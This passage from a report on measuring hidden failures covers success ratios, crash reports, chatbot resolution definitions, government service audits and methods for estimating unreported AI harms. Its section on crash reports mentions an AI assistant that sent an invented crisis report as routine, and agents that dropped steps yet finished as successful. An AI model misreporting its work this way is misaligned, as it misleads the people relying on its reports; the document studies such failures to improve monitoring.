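The usual measure of a service's availability is its success ratio, the share of requests that succeed. In *Meaningful Availability*, Google engineers Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) describe two faults in this ratio as a measure of what users experience. Very active users dominate it. In one large group, 1 per cent of users produced 62 per cent of all events. Users also change how many requests they send during an outage, because some retry repeatedly and others give up.

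Their alternative, user-uptime, adds up time instead of requests:

user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

The measure uses each person's own requests to determine whether the service was up. The time from a successful request to that person's next request counts as uptime, and the time after a failed one counts as downtime. If the gap between two requests is longer than a cutoff (30 minutes for Gmail), the person counts as inactive and the gap is left out.

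In an invented example, Ana and Ben use an email service from 9:00 to 10:00. Ana makes 240 requests, all successful. Ben makes one every five minutes, but the service is down for him from 9:30 to 9:45. He has 45 minutes of uptime and Ana has 60, so user-uptime is 105/120, or 87.5 per cent. The success ratio depends on what Ben does during the outage:

| Ben's behaviour | Success ratio | User-uptime |
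|---|---|---|
| Tries every five minutes | 98.8% | 87.5% |
| His email program retries every ten seconds | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Gives up after one failure, returns at 9:45 | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| Gives up after one failure, stays away all day | 99.6% | 100% |

User-uptime is clearly the better measure for the first three rows. Hauer and colleagues found a real case like the second row, in which an outside program kept trying to synchronise a few users' large mailboxes. Its failed requests lowered the success ratio of a customer with more than 100,000 users, although those users could still read their email.

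The last row shows no downtime because Ben doesn't return within the 30-minute cutoff, so the time after his failed request counts as inactivity. The cutoff exists for people who finish work or go on holiday, and Hauer and colleagues report that longer cutoffs made little difference to their results. That is reassuring for email, which people need and return to, but it would be risky to assume the same for a benefits chatbot that a claimant might try only once.

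The team also looks for the worst minute, hour and day within each month. A service that fails for ten seconds every hour is down for as long over a quarter as one that fails once for six hours. Users can get past the short failures by trying again, so they are much less likely to complain about them. Google found that two of its products had the same monthly availability after scaling, but one had a single four-hour episode and the other had a constant series of short faults.

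### What automatic crash reports revealed

A user whose word processor crashes will usually restart it and carry on. *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, first published in 2009, describes Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft began using in 1999 to collect reports of such crashes automatically. When a program crashes or freezes, Windows asks the user for permission to send a report. Most reports contain only a label for the probable fault, and each adds one to the count for that label. The system ran on about a billion computers and could process more than 100 million reports a day.

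The reports revealed much that testing and complaints had missed. After searching the code of Windows Vista extensively with other tools, programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that the system found in trial versions. In 2007, reports began to arrive of a fault in computers with a particular processor. The manufacturer had already documented the fault but did not know how often it occurred. It released a correction, and within two days reports fell to a fifth of their peak.

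Across several Microsoft products, programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to fix a bug reported automatically by the software than one reported directly by a person. The automatic reports recorded what was happening inside the computer, while people could describe only what they saw. The ratio shows that automatic reports were more useful for repairs, but it doesn't measure how many crashes people left unreported.

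Even these counts measure reports, not people. When malicious software called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in a loop, one computer sent 27,000 reports. Users can also refuse permission to send reports, and a computer that can't start or connect to the internet can't send any.

The largest gap in crash reports is wrong answers. A spreadsheet that adds up a column incorrectly but keeps running triggers no crash report, however much the mistake costs. Most failures of AI systems are of this kind. When a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, its server still records the request as completed.

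*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 such silent failures in an AI assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs for one person. In one, an error page got into the assistant's stored data, and the language model turned it into a confident analysis of an invented crisis at Hugging Face and sent it to the user as a routine report. Most of the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during the incidents. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output noticed about 70 per cent of them.

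The 70 per cent figure can't be applied to AI failures in general, because it comes from one system and Wu selected only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time. Failures that nobody has yet noticed are also missing. In a review of 15 of the incidents, automated checks had prevented none of them beforehand, but afterwards could block 87 per cent from recurring.

AI agents can also skip part of a task without reporting an error. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, on 19 scenarios. In 3 of them the agent dropped a step, logged no warning and finished as though it had succeeded. The paper proposes a competing design, so its choice of scenarios may be unfavourable to LangGraph. Still, all three would count as successes in a completion rate, and the missing step would show up only if someone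 compared what the agent did with what it should have done.

### Failure demand at the UK tax authority

People who get a wrong answer or none often contact the organisation again. Managers call this failure demand, meaning contact that arises because something was not done, or not done right, the first time. It can be a useful sign of hidden failures, as calls were in the Child Benefit case.

HMRC estimated that failure demand made up 72 per cent of the telephone calls it received in 2023–24, up from 65 per cent in 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). The Treasury minister Lord Livermore gave figures of 70 per cent for 2022–23, 72 per cent for 2023–24 and 76 per cent for 2024–25 in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025). He also said that no data existed for 2021–22 or earlier, which is hard to reconcile with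 the 2018–19 figure. That figure may rest on a different method, so the trend since 2022–23 is safer to use.

These percentages include more than HMRC's own mistakes. Livermore stressed in the answer that the category also covers errors by customers and employers, and some calls about information that the caller could in theory have found online. It also includes requests for progress updates, even when HMRC is still within its own target time. Such requests, whether or not the target had passed, made up at least 13 per cent of calls in 2023–24. HMRC does not publish a split between its own errors and everyone else's, although Livermore had been asked for one.

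The share can also rise without any increase in failures. Suppose 72 of every 100 calls are failure demand, and 5 of the other 28 callers switch to the website. Failure demand is then 72 of 95 calls, or 76 per cent. HMRC has been moving simple queries online, which could explain part of the recent rise. Counting failure calls per 1,000 taxpayers would avoid the problem.

A second difficulty is that many call attempts are never answered. The National Audit Office reports that people tried to call HMRC 38 million times in 2022–23 and advisers answered 20.5 million. In 2023–24 the estimates were 36.5 million attempts and 16 million answers. The 2023–24 difference of about 20 million is a number of attempts, not people, and some of those attempts ended when the caller hung up after hearing a useful recorded message.

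HMRC also deflected nearly a third of calls in the first 11 months of 2023–24, using a recorded message to direct the caller to a website. After some of these messages, the system ended the call. At the time, HMRC didn't know how many of the callers then solved their problem online. There is some reason to doubt that most did. When the National Audit Office tried HMRC's digital assistant, about half of the sampled queries would have needed an adviser. In HMRC's 2022 survey, 69 per cent of people who had used both the telephone and online services said they had phoned because they couldn't resolve the matter online.

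### When a chatbot conversation counts as resolved

Companies that sell customer service bots usually measure success by the share of conversations that the bot resolves, or "contains", without a human. Their documents are good evidence of how they define these terms, but not of how well the products work.

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer says that the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. If a customer leaves in frustration, Intercom therefore counts the conversation as resolved and bills for it, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person.

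The definition partly protects the buyer. Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, and it doesn't count a conversation in which Fin asked a question and got no reply. But if a customer asks for a person, Fin may be set to collect more information first. Sher writes that if the customer then stops replying, the conversation still counts as resolved.

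The rules have confused even Intercom. In May 2025 it told customers that a conversation wouldn't count as a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. The forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, started by bosbeest (2025), records that Intercom withdrew this statement a few weeks later.

Silence is as hard to interpret here as it was in HMRC's enquiries, since many satisfied people close a chat without saying thank you. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, customers confirm 200 answers, leave silently after 500 and ask for more help in 300. The resolution rate could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, and the supplier's definition gives 70. Intercom reports the confirmed and assumed rates separately, so a company that uses Fin can look up both, and anyone judging the company's claims can ask for them.

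Zendesk, another supplier, changed its formula in 2026. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes "contained" resolutions, which the AI handles without human involvement or follow-up, from "verified" ones, for which other signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The headline rate counted only verified resolutions until 18 May, when Zendesk began counting contained ones as well.

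Suppose a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 350 are verified, 250 contained and 400 neither. Counting contained conversations as well as verified ones raises its rate from 35 to 60 per cent, although the bot answers no better than before. Zendesk warned customers to expect an increase and still bills only for verified resolutions. It is also reclassifying up to two years of old conversations, which makes the new charts consistent. But a manager who compares a current chart with a report printed in April could mistake the change in definition for an improvement in the bot.

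### Cases in which calls or audits contradicted the metric

In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, introduced an AI voice bot that asks callers what they need and directs them to a specialist, iTnews reported in *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the bank claimed the bot was reducing calls, while staff saw calls rising and managers offering overtime.

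The bank had expected 2,000 fewer calls a week. According to The Market Online, calls increased, and the bank conceded to Australia's workplace tribunal that its assessment had been flawed. It apologised and reversed the cuts. The union was a party to the dispute, and the increase doesn't prove that the bot caused extra calls, since demand may have grown for other reasons. But the people answering the phones evidently had better information about the workload than the bank used when it decided to cut jobs.

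American auditors found a similar weakness at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined a scripted chatbot and the live chat with human staff that follows it, neither of which is generative AI. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) describes a code called "resolved or deflected". Staff use it both when they have answered the taxpayer's question and when they have referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS. The IRS leaves out abandoned chats, in which the taxpayer leaves before reaching a member of staff. TIGTA put them back in:

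| Live chats, February 2023 to December 2024 | Number | Share of all | Share without abandoned chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% | 58% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% | 26% |
| Told to telephone instead | 81,377 | 13% | 16% |
| Abandoned | 136,838 | 22% | left out |

Leaving out people who gave up raises the resolved share by 12 percentage points. The effect was growing, because abandoned chats tripled from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024.

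None of these numbers is precise. The IRS's reports contained about 22,600 more outcome codes than chats, and in one hour they showed a single employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows three. TIGTA found that the IRS couldn't substantiate its officials' claim that the chatbot had reduced telephone demand, because the agency had never analysed how the chat service performed. When the auditors typed in their own questions, they found 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot didn't recognise and 29 responses with too little information.

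An official figure can be accurate and still omit the people who got no help. The inspector general of the Social Security Administration, the US pensions and disability agency, recalculated the agency's telephone statistics and found them correct (SSA OIG, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, 2025). In September 2025 the average time to answer a call was 7 minutes, a figure that counts each accepted callback as a wait of zero. Callers who stayed on the line until an employee answered waited 19 minutes on average, and those who accepted a callback waited about an hour.

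About 25 million calls that year ended without any service, and the waiting times exclude all of them. Some callers hung up, some heard a busy message, and some had requested a callback that the agency cancelled at the end of the day. The agency served 68 million callers in the same period. Someone who gave up three times and got through on the fourth call would add three to the 25 million and one to the 68 million.

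Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month at the Social Security Administration, up from 300,000 the year before, which works out to about half of the callers served. The automation included an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions. In the agency's survey, 87 per cent of respondents said their issue was resolved at the first contact. But the agency's Office of the Inspector General notes that callers who spoke only to the automated service didn't receive the survey, so the 87 per cent doesn't show how often the chatbot resolved callers' issues.

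Listening to the conversations is slower but much more informative. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS telephone lines staffed by people. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 52 of the callers, or 26 per cent, had not received good service, which suggests about 1 million poor calls among the 3.8 million received in three months. The margin of error for a sample of 200 is roughly 6 percentage points either way. The same method would work for a chatbot, provided the reviewers know the right answers.

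### Four measures to ask for

Anyone who receives a completion or resolution rate can ask the operator for four further measures. Each has its own blind spot:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success | People whose first attempt solved the problem, divided by everyone who tried | Wrong answers that the user believed |
| Attempts per completed task | All attempts, divided by completed tasks | People who give up |
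| Repeat contact within seven days | Conversations followed by another contact about the same problem, divided by conversations counted as resolved | People who give up or find help elsewhere |
| Outcomes of those who left | Share of a random sample of silent leavers whose problem was solved | People who don't answer the survey |

The second measure shows how much effort each success takes, but not how many people give up, so it should be reported with the number who left. In the example of random failures, people make 1.25 attempts for every appointment, whether everyone keeps trying or 30 per cent leave after each failure. The figure stays the same because leaving removes both people's further attempts and the successes those attempts might have brought.

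Counting repeat contacts only works if the operator follows the customer across every channel. Intercom can remove a charge when someone reopens the same chat, but it may have no record of a telephone call the next day. In the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), one participant explains how to find such calls. The company exports the resolved chats, matches them to emails and calls from the same customer within 72 hours and then within seven days, and reads a sample to exclude new problems. If the bot promised a refund, the company should also check its payment records for it.

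Nobody in the thread gave a measured rate of how often customers came back. One participant who had audited a service with about 2,000 conversations a month found only a handful of wrong resolutions, and mostly blamed customers for not following good instructions. This evidence is anecdotal, and several others in the thread were developing products to sell, but it is a reason not to assume that every resolution rate is badly inflated. The seven-day limit is also arbitrary, because a customer promised a refund in ten days has no reason to call before then.

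The outcomes of people who left are the hardest to obtain and probably the most valuable. Surveys at the end of a conversation miss people whose call was cut off or who never reached the right department. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* therefore suggests inviting callers to take the survey at the beginning and recording their contact details in case the call fails. This independent office within the IRS also asked for a measure of whether bots resolve taxpayers' problems. The IRS replied that it already asks users in surveys whether they were satisfied and whether the bot helped.

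Suppose a company counts 7,000 of 10,000 chats as resolved, 5,000 of them because the customer left without replying. It contacts a random 400 of those 5,000 customers. All of them reply, and 100 say the answer didn't solve their problem. That implies about 1,250 failures among the 5,000, give or take 200. The resolution rate then falls from 70 to about 57 per cent, even if the answers in the other 2,000 chats, which customers confirmed, were all right. The company also asks the 100 what they did next. Forty contacted it again, 25 got help from a friend or another website, and 35 gave up. If the company had counted only repeat contacts, it would have found 40 of the 100 failures.

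## Estimating how many failures stay hidden

Analysts can estimate how many failures an operator's records count as successes by contacting a random sample of silent customers. They can also audit closed cases, compare overlapping lists, survey the affected population, measure the timing of repeat reports of one event, or scale up a provider's usage data. Each of these five other methods depends on an assumption that can make the result several times too high or too low.

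Several examples below use the invented benefits agency again. Suppose that in one year it makes 50,000 decisions that draw no complaints, and upholds complaints from 120 other people.

### Auditing cases without a complaint

The agency lists the 50,000 cases, draws 400 at random and gives them to reviewers who took no part in the decisions. The reviewers agree on what counts as wrong before they open a file. They find 12 wrong decisions, or 3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for luck in the draw, runs from about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent. That means about 1,500 wrong decisions across all 50,000 cases, and plausibly from 800 to 2,600. This range is far narrower than the agency could get from appeal figures alone.

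The method assumes that reviewers can recognise a wrong decision from the file. Like doctors who review hospital records, they can't find what nobody wrote down. If the files reveal only 60 per cent of the wrong decisions, and reviewers found 12, there were actually 20, and the true rate is 5 per cent.

A sample of 400 is also too small to detect rare failures reliably. If 1 decision in 10,000 is disastrously wrong, the reviewers have a 96 per cent chance of finding no such case. When they find none, a common rule is to divide 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit on the failure rate. Here the limit is 0.75 per cent, which still allows for up to 375 such decisions among the 50,000.

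Auditing a larger share of suspicious files helps, provided the analyst weights the results. Suppose 5,000 of the files show a manual correction, such as a changed date of birth, and the other 45,000 do not. Reviewers check 200 files from each group and find 16 wrong decisions in the first (8 per cent) and 4 in the second (2 per cent). That implies 400 wrong decisions among the corrected files and 900 among the rest, or 2.6 per cent overall. Pooling the 400 reviewed files without weights would give 5 per cent, almost twice as much.

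The audit can't supply the shares that the absorption formula needs unless the agency also contacts the people affected and asks who helped them. If 9 of the 12 say that a relative helped them get by, the share is 75 per cent, but the sample is so small that the confidence interval runs from 43 to 95 per cent. The agency would have to audit more than 3,000 files to find 100 wrong decisions to ask about.

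### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method with overlapping lists of patients, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains.

Suppose the agency's complaints log holds 120 people, a charity has helped 90 people with the same fault, and 18 people are on both lists. The log contains 18 of the charity's 90 clients, or 20 per cent. If it also contains 20 per cent of everyone affected, the total is 600:

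120 × 90 / 18 = 600

The two lists name 192 different people between them, so the estimate adds 408 whom neither list contains. With few matches, this formula tends to give too high an answer, and with no matches it gives none. The Chapman correction adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

(121 × 91 / 19) − 1 ≈ 579

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 370 to 790, because the result rests on only 18 matches.

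The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. In each row of this table the true number is 600, and the simple formula gives the estimate:

| What happens | In the log | Charity's clients | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 120 | 90 | 18 | 600 |
| The charity helps 27 more of its clients to complain | 147 | 90 | 45 | 294 |
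| 12 people who complain get their money and no longer need the charity | 120 | 78 | 6 | 1,560 |
| Misspelled names hide 3 matches | 120 | 90 | 15 | 720 |

Analysts can't test the assumption with only two lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends at least three. But a third list doesn't necessarily solve the problem, as Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Recapture or Precapture?* using English data on people who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine.

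The lists came from drug treatment, arrests for possession and probation, and together named 192,551 people. Police and probation officers refer people to treatment, so many people were on two lists because of a referral. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model would have selected the one that gave 927,000, which experts considered infeasible. The confidence intervals of the four estimates didn't overlap, because such intervals account for chance but not for a wrong model.

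Jones and colleagues recommend choosing lists that don't get their entries from one another, or recording who referred each person and when. In the table's second row, the charity could mark the 27 complaints it prompted. Removing them from both the log and the overlap brings the estimate back to 600.

Such corrections cannot account for people who had no chance of being on either list. Suppose another 1,000 people lost a payment, borrowed from relatives and would never have contacted the agency or the charity. The lists would still hold 120 and 90 people, with 18 on both, and the formula would still give 600. Capture–recapture estimates the number of people who might have sought help from these organisations, so it can miss failures that people handle with help from their families.

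### Surveying the affected population

A survey can reach those people because it asks everyone, not only those who sought help. The best evidence of how much difference this makes comes from fraud. Fraud also causes many losses that victims never report to an authority, though it is a crime rather than a failure of an automated system.

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed public surveys about fraud from 2005, 2011 and 2017 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In about 45 per cent of cases, victims complained to someone beyond their family and friends, most often the seller or manufacturer. Only 4.8 per cent complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies. On average, there was one complaint to these bodies for about every 21 victims.

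In a US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey covering 2017, 77 per cent of victims of financial fraud had told family or friends, but only 31 per cent had told their bank or another payment provider.

Applying the average of 21 victims per complaint to a particular kind of fraud is risky. Anderson found that about 20 per cent of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to one of these bodies, but under 1 per cent of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. A thousand complaints could therefore mean 5,000 victims or more than 100,000. Reporting also varies between communities. Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) cites an FTC study that found people in heavily Black areas 44 per cent less likely to complain relative to how often they were victims. A complaint from those areas would therefore represent about 37 victims, assuming one from elsewhere represents 21.

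Mengesha and colleagues applied the 4.8 per cent figure to complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment scams, a type of fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. From about 62,000 complaints in 2025, they estimated 1.24 million victims. They have low confidence in this estimate, partly because nobody knows how many of the scams used AI. The surveys are also old, and they cover complaints to any government agency, so the share that reaches the FBI alone may be smaller. But people may be more willing to report losing their savings than buying a useless diet pill.

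Surveys can also disagree widely. For 2017, the Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 1.25 per cent of adults had been victims of financial fraud, while the FTC found that 15.9 per cent had been victims of fraud. In a pilot survey by the FINRA Foundation, an American investor education charity, half of the respondents reported fraud in the past year. The Stanford Center on Longevity (2016) attributes such differences to the surveys' samples, time periods, definitions and question wording.

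Rare harms are also hard to count because even a small share of mistaken answers can outnumber the correct reports. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 respondents lost a benefit payment through an error, and all 100 say so. If 2 per cent of the other 9,900 wrongly say yes, perhaps because they misread the question or remember something from years ago, the survey gains 198 false cases. The total is then 298, or about 3 per cent of respondents, and two-thirds of those cases are mistaken. Surveying more people doesn't help, since the mistaken answers grow in proportion.

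If *f* is the share of unaffected people who say yes, and *s* the share of affected people who do, the analyst can correct the result:

true share = (share who say yes − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *f* at 2 per cent and *s* at 100 per cent, this gives the true figure of 1 per cent. But *f* is hard to measure, and a small error in it changes the result considerably. If *f* is set at 1 per cent, the corrected figure is 2 per cent, and if *f* is set at 2.5 per cent, it is about 0.5 per cent. With respondents' consent, the agency could check the files of everyone who says yes and a sample of those who say no.

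People may also fail to report a real loss in a survey. *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* warns that surveys seriously under-count rare, stigmatised and vulnerable groups. Someone may answer no because they are ashamed of having believed a chatbot, or because they never realised that a machine had made the decision.

Surveys of AI use are easier to find than surveys of AI harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from December 2025 in which 32 per cent of American adults had used chatbots for health information, and one from earlier that year in which 52 per cent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions. These figures measure exposure, but not how many of the answers were wrong or what people lost by following them.

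A survey of harm should cover events that people can recognise. "Did a benefit payment stop in the past 12 months although you were entitled to it?" is a better question than "Has AI harmed you?" Interviewers can then ask who helped and how much time or money that took, and investigators can later establish whether an automated system caused the event.

### Timing repeat reports of one event

Several people may report the same failure, such as a city chatbot giving everyone who asks the same wrong parking rule. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg use duplicate reports to estimate, without knowing how many problems exist, how readily people report them.

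The first report shows that a problem exists. The analyst starts a clock at that moment, counts further reports and stops when an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends:

reporting rate = all later reports / all time watched after the first report

Suppose a city learns of 40 wrong chatbot answers, watches them for a combined 400 days and receives 20 further reports. Each wrong answer then draws 20/400, or 0.05, reports a day, so the first report takes 20 days on average. If a wrong answer stays online for 30 days unless somebody reports it, the chance that somebody does so within those 30 days is 78 per cent. Dividing the 40 known answers by 0.78 gives an estimate of about 51 in all, 11 of them hidden.

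The count must exclude each problem's first report, because the city knows only about problems that somebody has reported at least once. Including first reports would give 60 reports in 400 days and triple the rate.

The team applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. These are their estimates of the average time before somebody reports a problem:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
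|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents of Queens took about twice as long to report comparable problems. A raw count would not have shown this, because areas with high reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer known incidents per tree. The number of days is less certain than the ratio, because the team's model treats about two-thirds of known incidents as getting no further report, and the delays in the table don't account for this.

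The method requires reports to be independent, so it suits fallen trees better than what the paper calls private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. In the benefits case, one woman made all nine calls, so they were not independent, and her sister knew about the problem only because the woman told her. The team removed repeat reports by the same caller because they are not independent. The method also fails if the operator deletes duplicates, or if a notice saying "we know about this problem" stops people from reporting it.

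Informal help can also distort the result, because community groups sometimes fix a problem without telling the city. If volunteers had corrected some of the wrong answers on local websites, so that people saw them for only 250 of the 400 days, the true rate would be 0.08 reports a day, not 0.05. The analyst would then overestimate how many wrong answers stay hidden.

### Scaling up a provider's usage data

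Private conversations have no witnesses, but the provider can search them. The figure of 0.15 per cent of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning, from which Mengesha and colleagues started, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The team turned it into a number of bad responses in three steps:

1. They estimated that chatbots had 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
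2. Applying the 0.15 per cent to these users week by week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that 60 per cent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. That leads to the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million bad responses.

The last step is the weakest, because the shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests rather than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its mental health tests around cases its models had handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. If the share of bad responses in ordinary conversations were a tenth as high, the estimate for 2025 would fall from 4 million to 400,000.

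The trend is better supported than the total. Between August and October 2025, the share of test responses that fell short dropped from 23 to 9 per cent, a reduction of about 61 per cent. OpenAI estimated a similar reduction of 65 per cent in real traffic. But both figures come from OpenAI and don't cover other chatbots.

Mengesha and colleagues found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. By their estimate from usage data, bad responses rose by a factor of only 1.7 while relevant conversations tripled, so the share of bad responses fell by nearly half. Of the 12 entries, six described individual cases, three were safety tests and three were general stories. One of the general stories was about OpenAI's own statement, so the database and the estimate are not fully independent. Their procedure for database counts also requires at least three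 matches in each year before stating a trend, and 2024 had two.

Detection errors affect the 0.15 per cent just as mistaken answers affect a survey. OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, and compares this with testing for a rare disease. It doesn't publish the error rates. If 0.05 per cent of users showed these signs and the software wrongly flagged another 0.1 per cent, the result would also be 0.15 per cent.

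Even a perfect detector of people at risk would not show how many of them AI had harmed. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts 0.15 per cent of 800 million weekly users into 1.2 million people. Many may have had suicidal thoughts before they opened the chatbot, and some may have found help through it. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a total number of people either, because one person may appear in many weeks.

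To estimate harm from this signal, an analyst would need to know what share of responses in real conversations are bad and how much a bad response increases the risk of harm. If 1 in 1,000 of the 4 million bad responses led to an injury that would not otherwise have happened, there would be 4,000 such injuries. At 1 in 100,000, there would be 40. No evidence supports either rate. A full account would also subtract the injuries that good responses prevented.

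### Choosing a method and reporting a range

The choice depends mainly on who could know about the failure:

| Method | Best suited to | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Decisions with a file that reviewers can judge | Misses errors that the file doesn't show |
| Overlapping lists | People who seek help from separate organisations | Too low if the organisations refer people to each other; omits people who seek no help |
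| Survey | Losses that people notice and remember | Too high for rare events; too low for shameful ones |
| Repeat reports | Public faults with independent witnesses | Unusable if only one household sees the fault |
| Usage data | Events that only the provider can count | Measures a warning sign instead of harm |

For decisions about individuals, a random audit is usually the best start because it doesn't depend on people complaining or remembering accurately. A second method is most useful if it has a different weakness. In the benefits example, the audit and the 120 upheld complaints together suggest 1,620 wrong decisions, while the two lists suggest about 580 people. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they describe different groups. Even the low end of the audit's range, about 900 with the complaints included, is higher than the top of the range from the lists. One likely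 reason is that many people asked only relatives for help or never noticed the error. The agency can check this by contacting people from the audited files.

The agency should publish one range that allows for chance and a wider one that also allows for doubtful assumptions. Allowing only for chance, the estimate is between 900 and 2,700 wrong decisions. If the files might reveal as few as 60 per cent of errors, the upper limit rises to about 4,400. If each wrong decision harmed somebody, the complaints log recorded about 7 per cent of the harm, or between 3 and 13 per cent using the wider range.

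The FTC's annual report on fraud against older Americans is a good model for estimating hidden failures. People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion in 2025. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that the FTC put the real cost at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, depending on the method, and said that under-reporting of large losses in particular is poorly understood.

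Those losses matter so much because a few victims account for most of the money. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) states that losses of $100,000 or more made up 70 per cent of the reported total. A rough calculation, not the FTC's own, puts the real total at about $62 billion if victims report 4.8 per cent of all losses, and about $21 billion if they report every loss of $100,000 or more and 4.8 per cent of the rest.

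A single headline figure does not show such choices. Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the cost of scams to Americans of all ages at $119 billion a year or more, about seven times the $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. The FTC's upper estimate for 2024 was $195.9 billion, 16 times the losses reported to it, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Readers need to know which assumption produced each multiplier before comparing these figures.

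### When to decline to estimate

Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if experts can't agree on a range. The FTC's range passes this test, since its top is about nine times its bottom.

The team judged that the evidence couldn't support an estimate for wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial recognition match, because yearly cases were in the single digits while searches were in the tens of thousands. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in the United States in 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but nobody has a full count for state and local police, who carry out most searches.

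The two-orders rule works only if the range reflects the real uncertainty. For the chatbot estimate, the team allowed for an error of a factor of two in either direction, which gives between 2 and 8 million bad responses in 2025. OpenAI's warning about its tests suggests that the lower limit should be far below 2 million. The case for declining to estimate is clearer for the number of injuries those responses caused, because nobody has measured the extra risk.

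An analyst who declines to estimate the number of hidden failures can still publish the number of confirmed cases as a minimum and list the missing data. For facial recognition, the missing data are how many searches state and local police run, how many searches lead to an arrest, and how many of those arrests are of the wrong person.

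## Setting up monitoring for a deployed AI system

An estimate of hidden failures covers only one past period, so an operator has to keep collecting evidence to notice a new fault while it is still doing damage.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 200,000 claims a year. The system approves 150,000 and makes adverse decisions on the other 50,000, meaning it refuses, cuts or stops a payment. The agency, or a regulator with access to its files, could monitor the system in six steps. The agency, its results and the staffing figures are invented, and the figures are only for rough planning.

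| Step | Staff time |
|---|---|
| 1. State the failure and who could suffer it | Three people for a week, then a day each quarter |
| 2. Follow a random sample of people to their outcome | One and a half full-time staff |
| 3. Agree a cause code with charities and helplines | A half-time coordinator, plus about 7 paid hours a week at the partner organisations |
| 4. Open a reporting channel | A half-time caseworker, and an analyst one day a week |
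| 5. Search the system's logs | A half-time reviewer, and an engineer one day a week |
| 6. Set triggers for a correction or pause | A panel of three, half a day a month |

This adds up to fewer than four full-time jobs. At $80,000 each, the cost is about $300,000 a year, or $1.50 per decision.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither this article nor the matching rule in the code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models specifies a method of analysis. A provider could collect a lot of data and still learn little about failures that families have dealt with themselves. The duty depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed, and it falls on the provider. An agency that buys its system from a company knows more than the company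 about what happened to claimants, so their contract should specify what data each collects.

### Step 1: State the failure and who could suffer it

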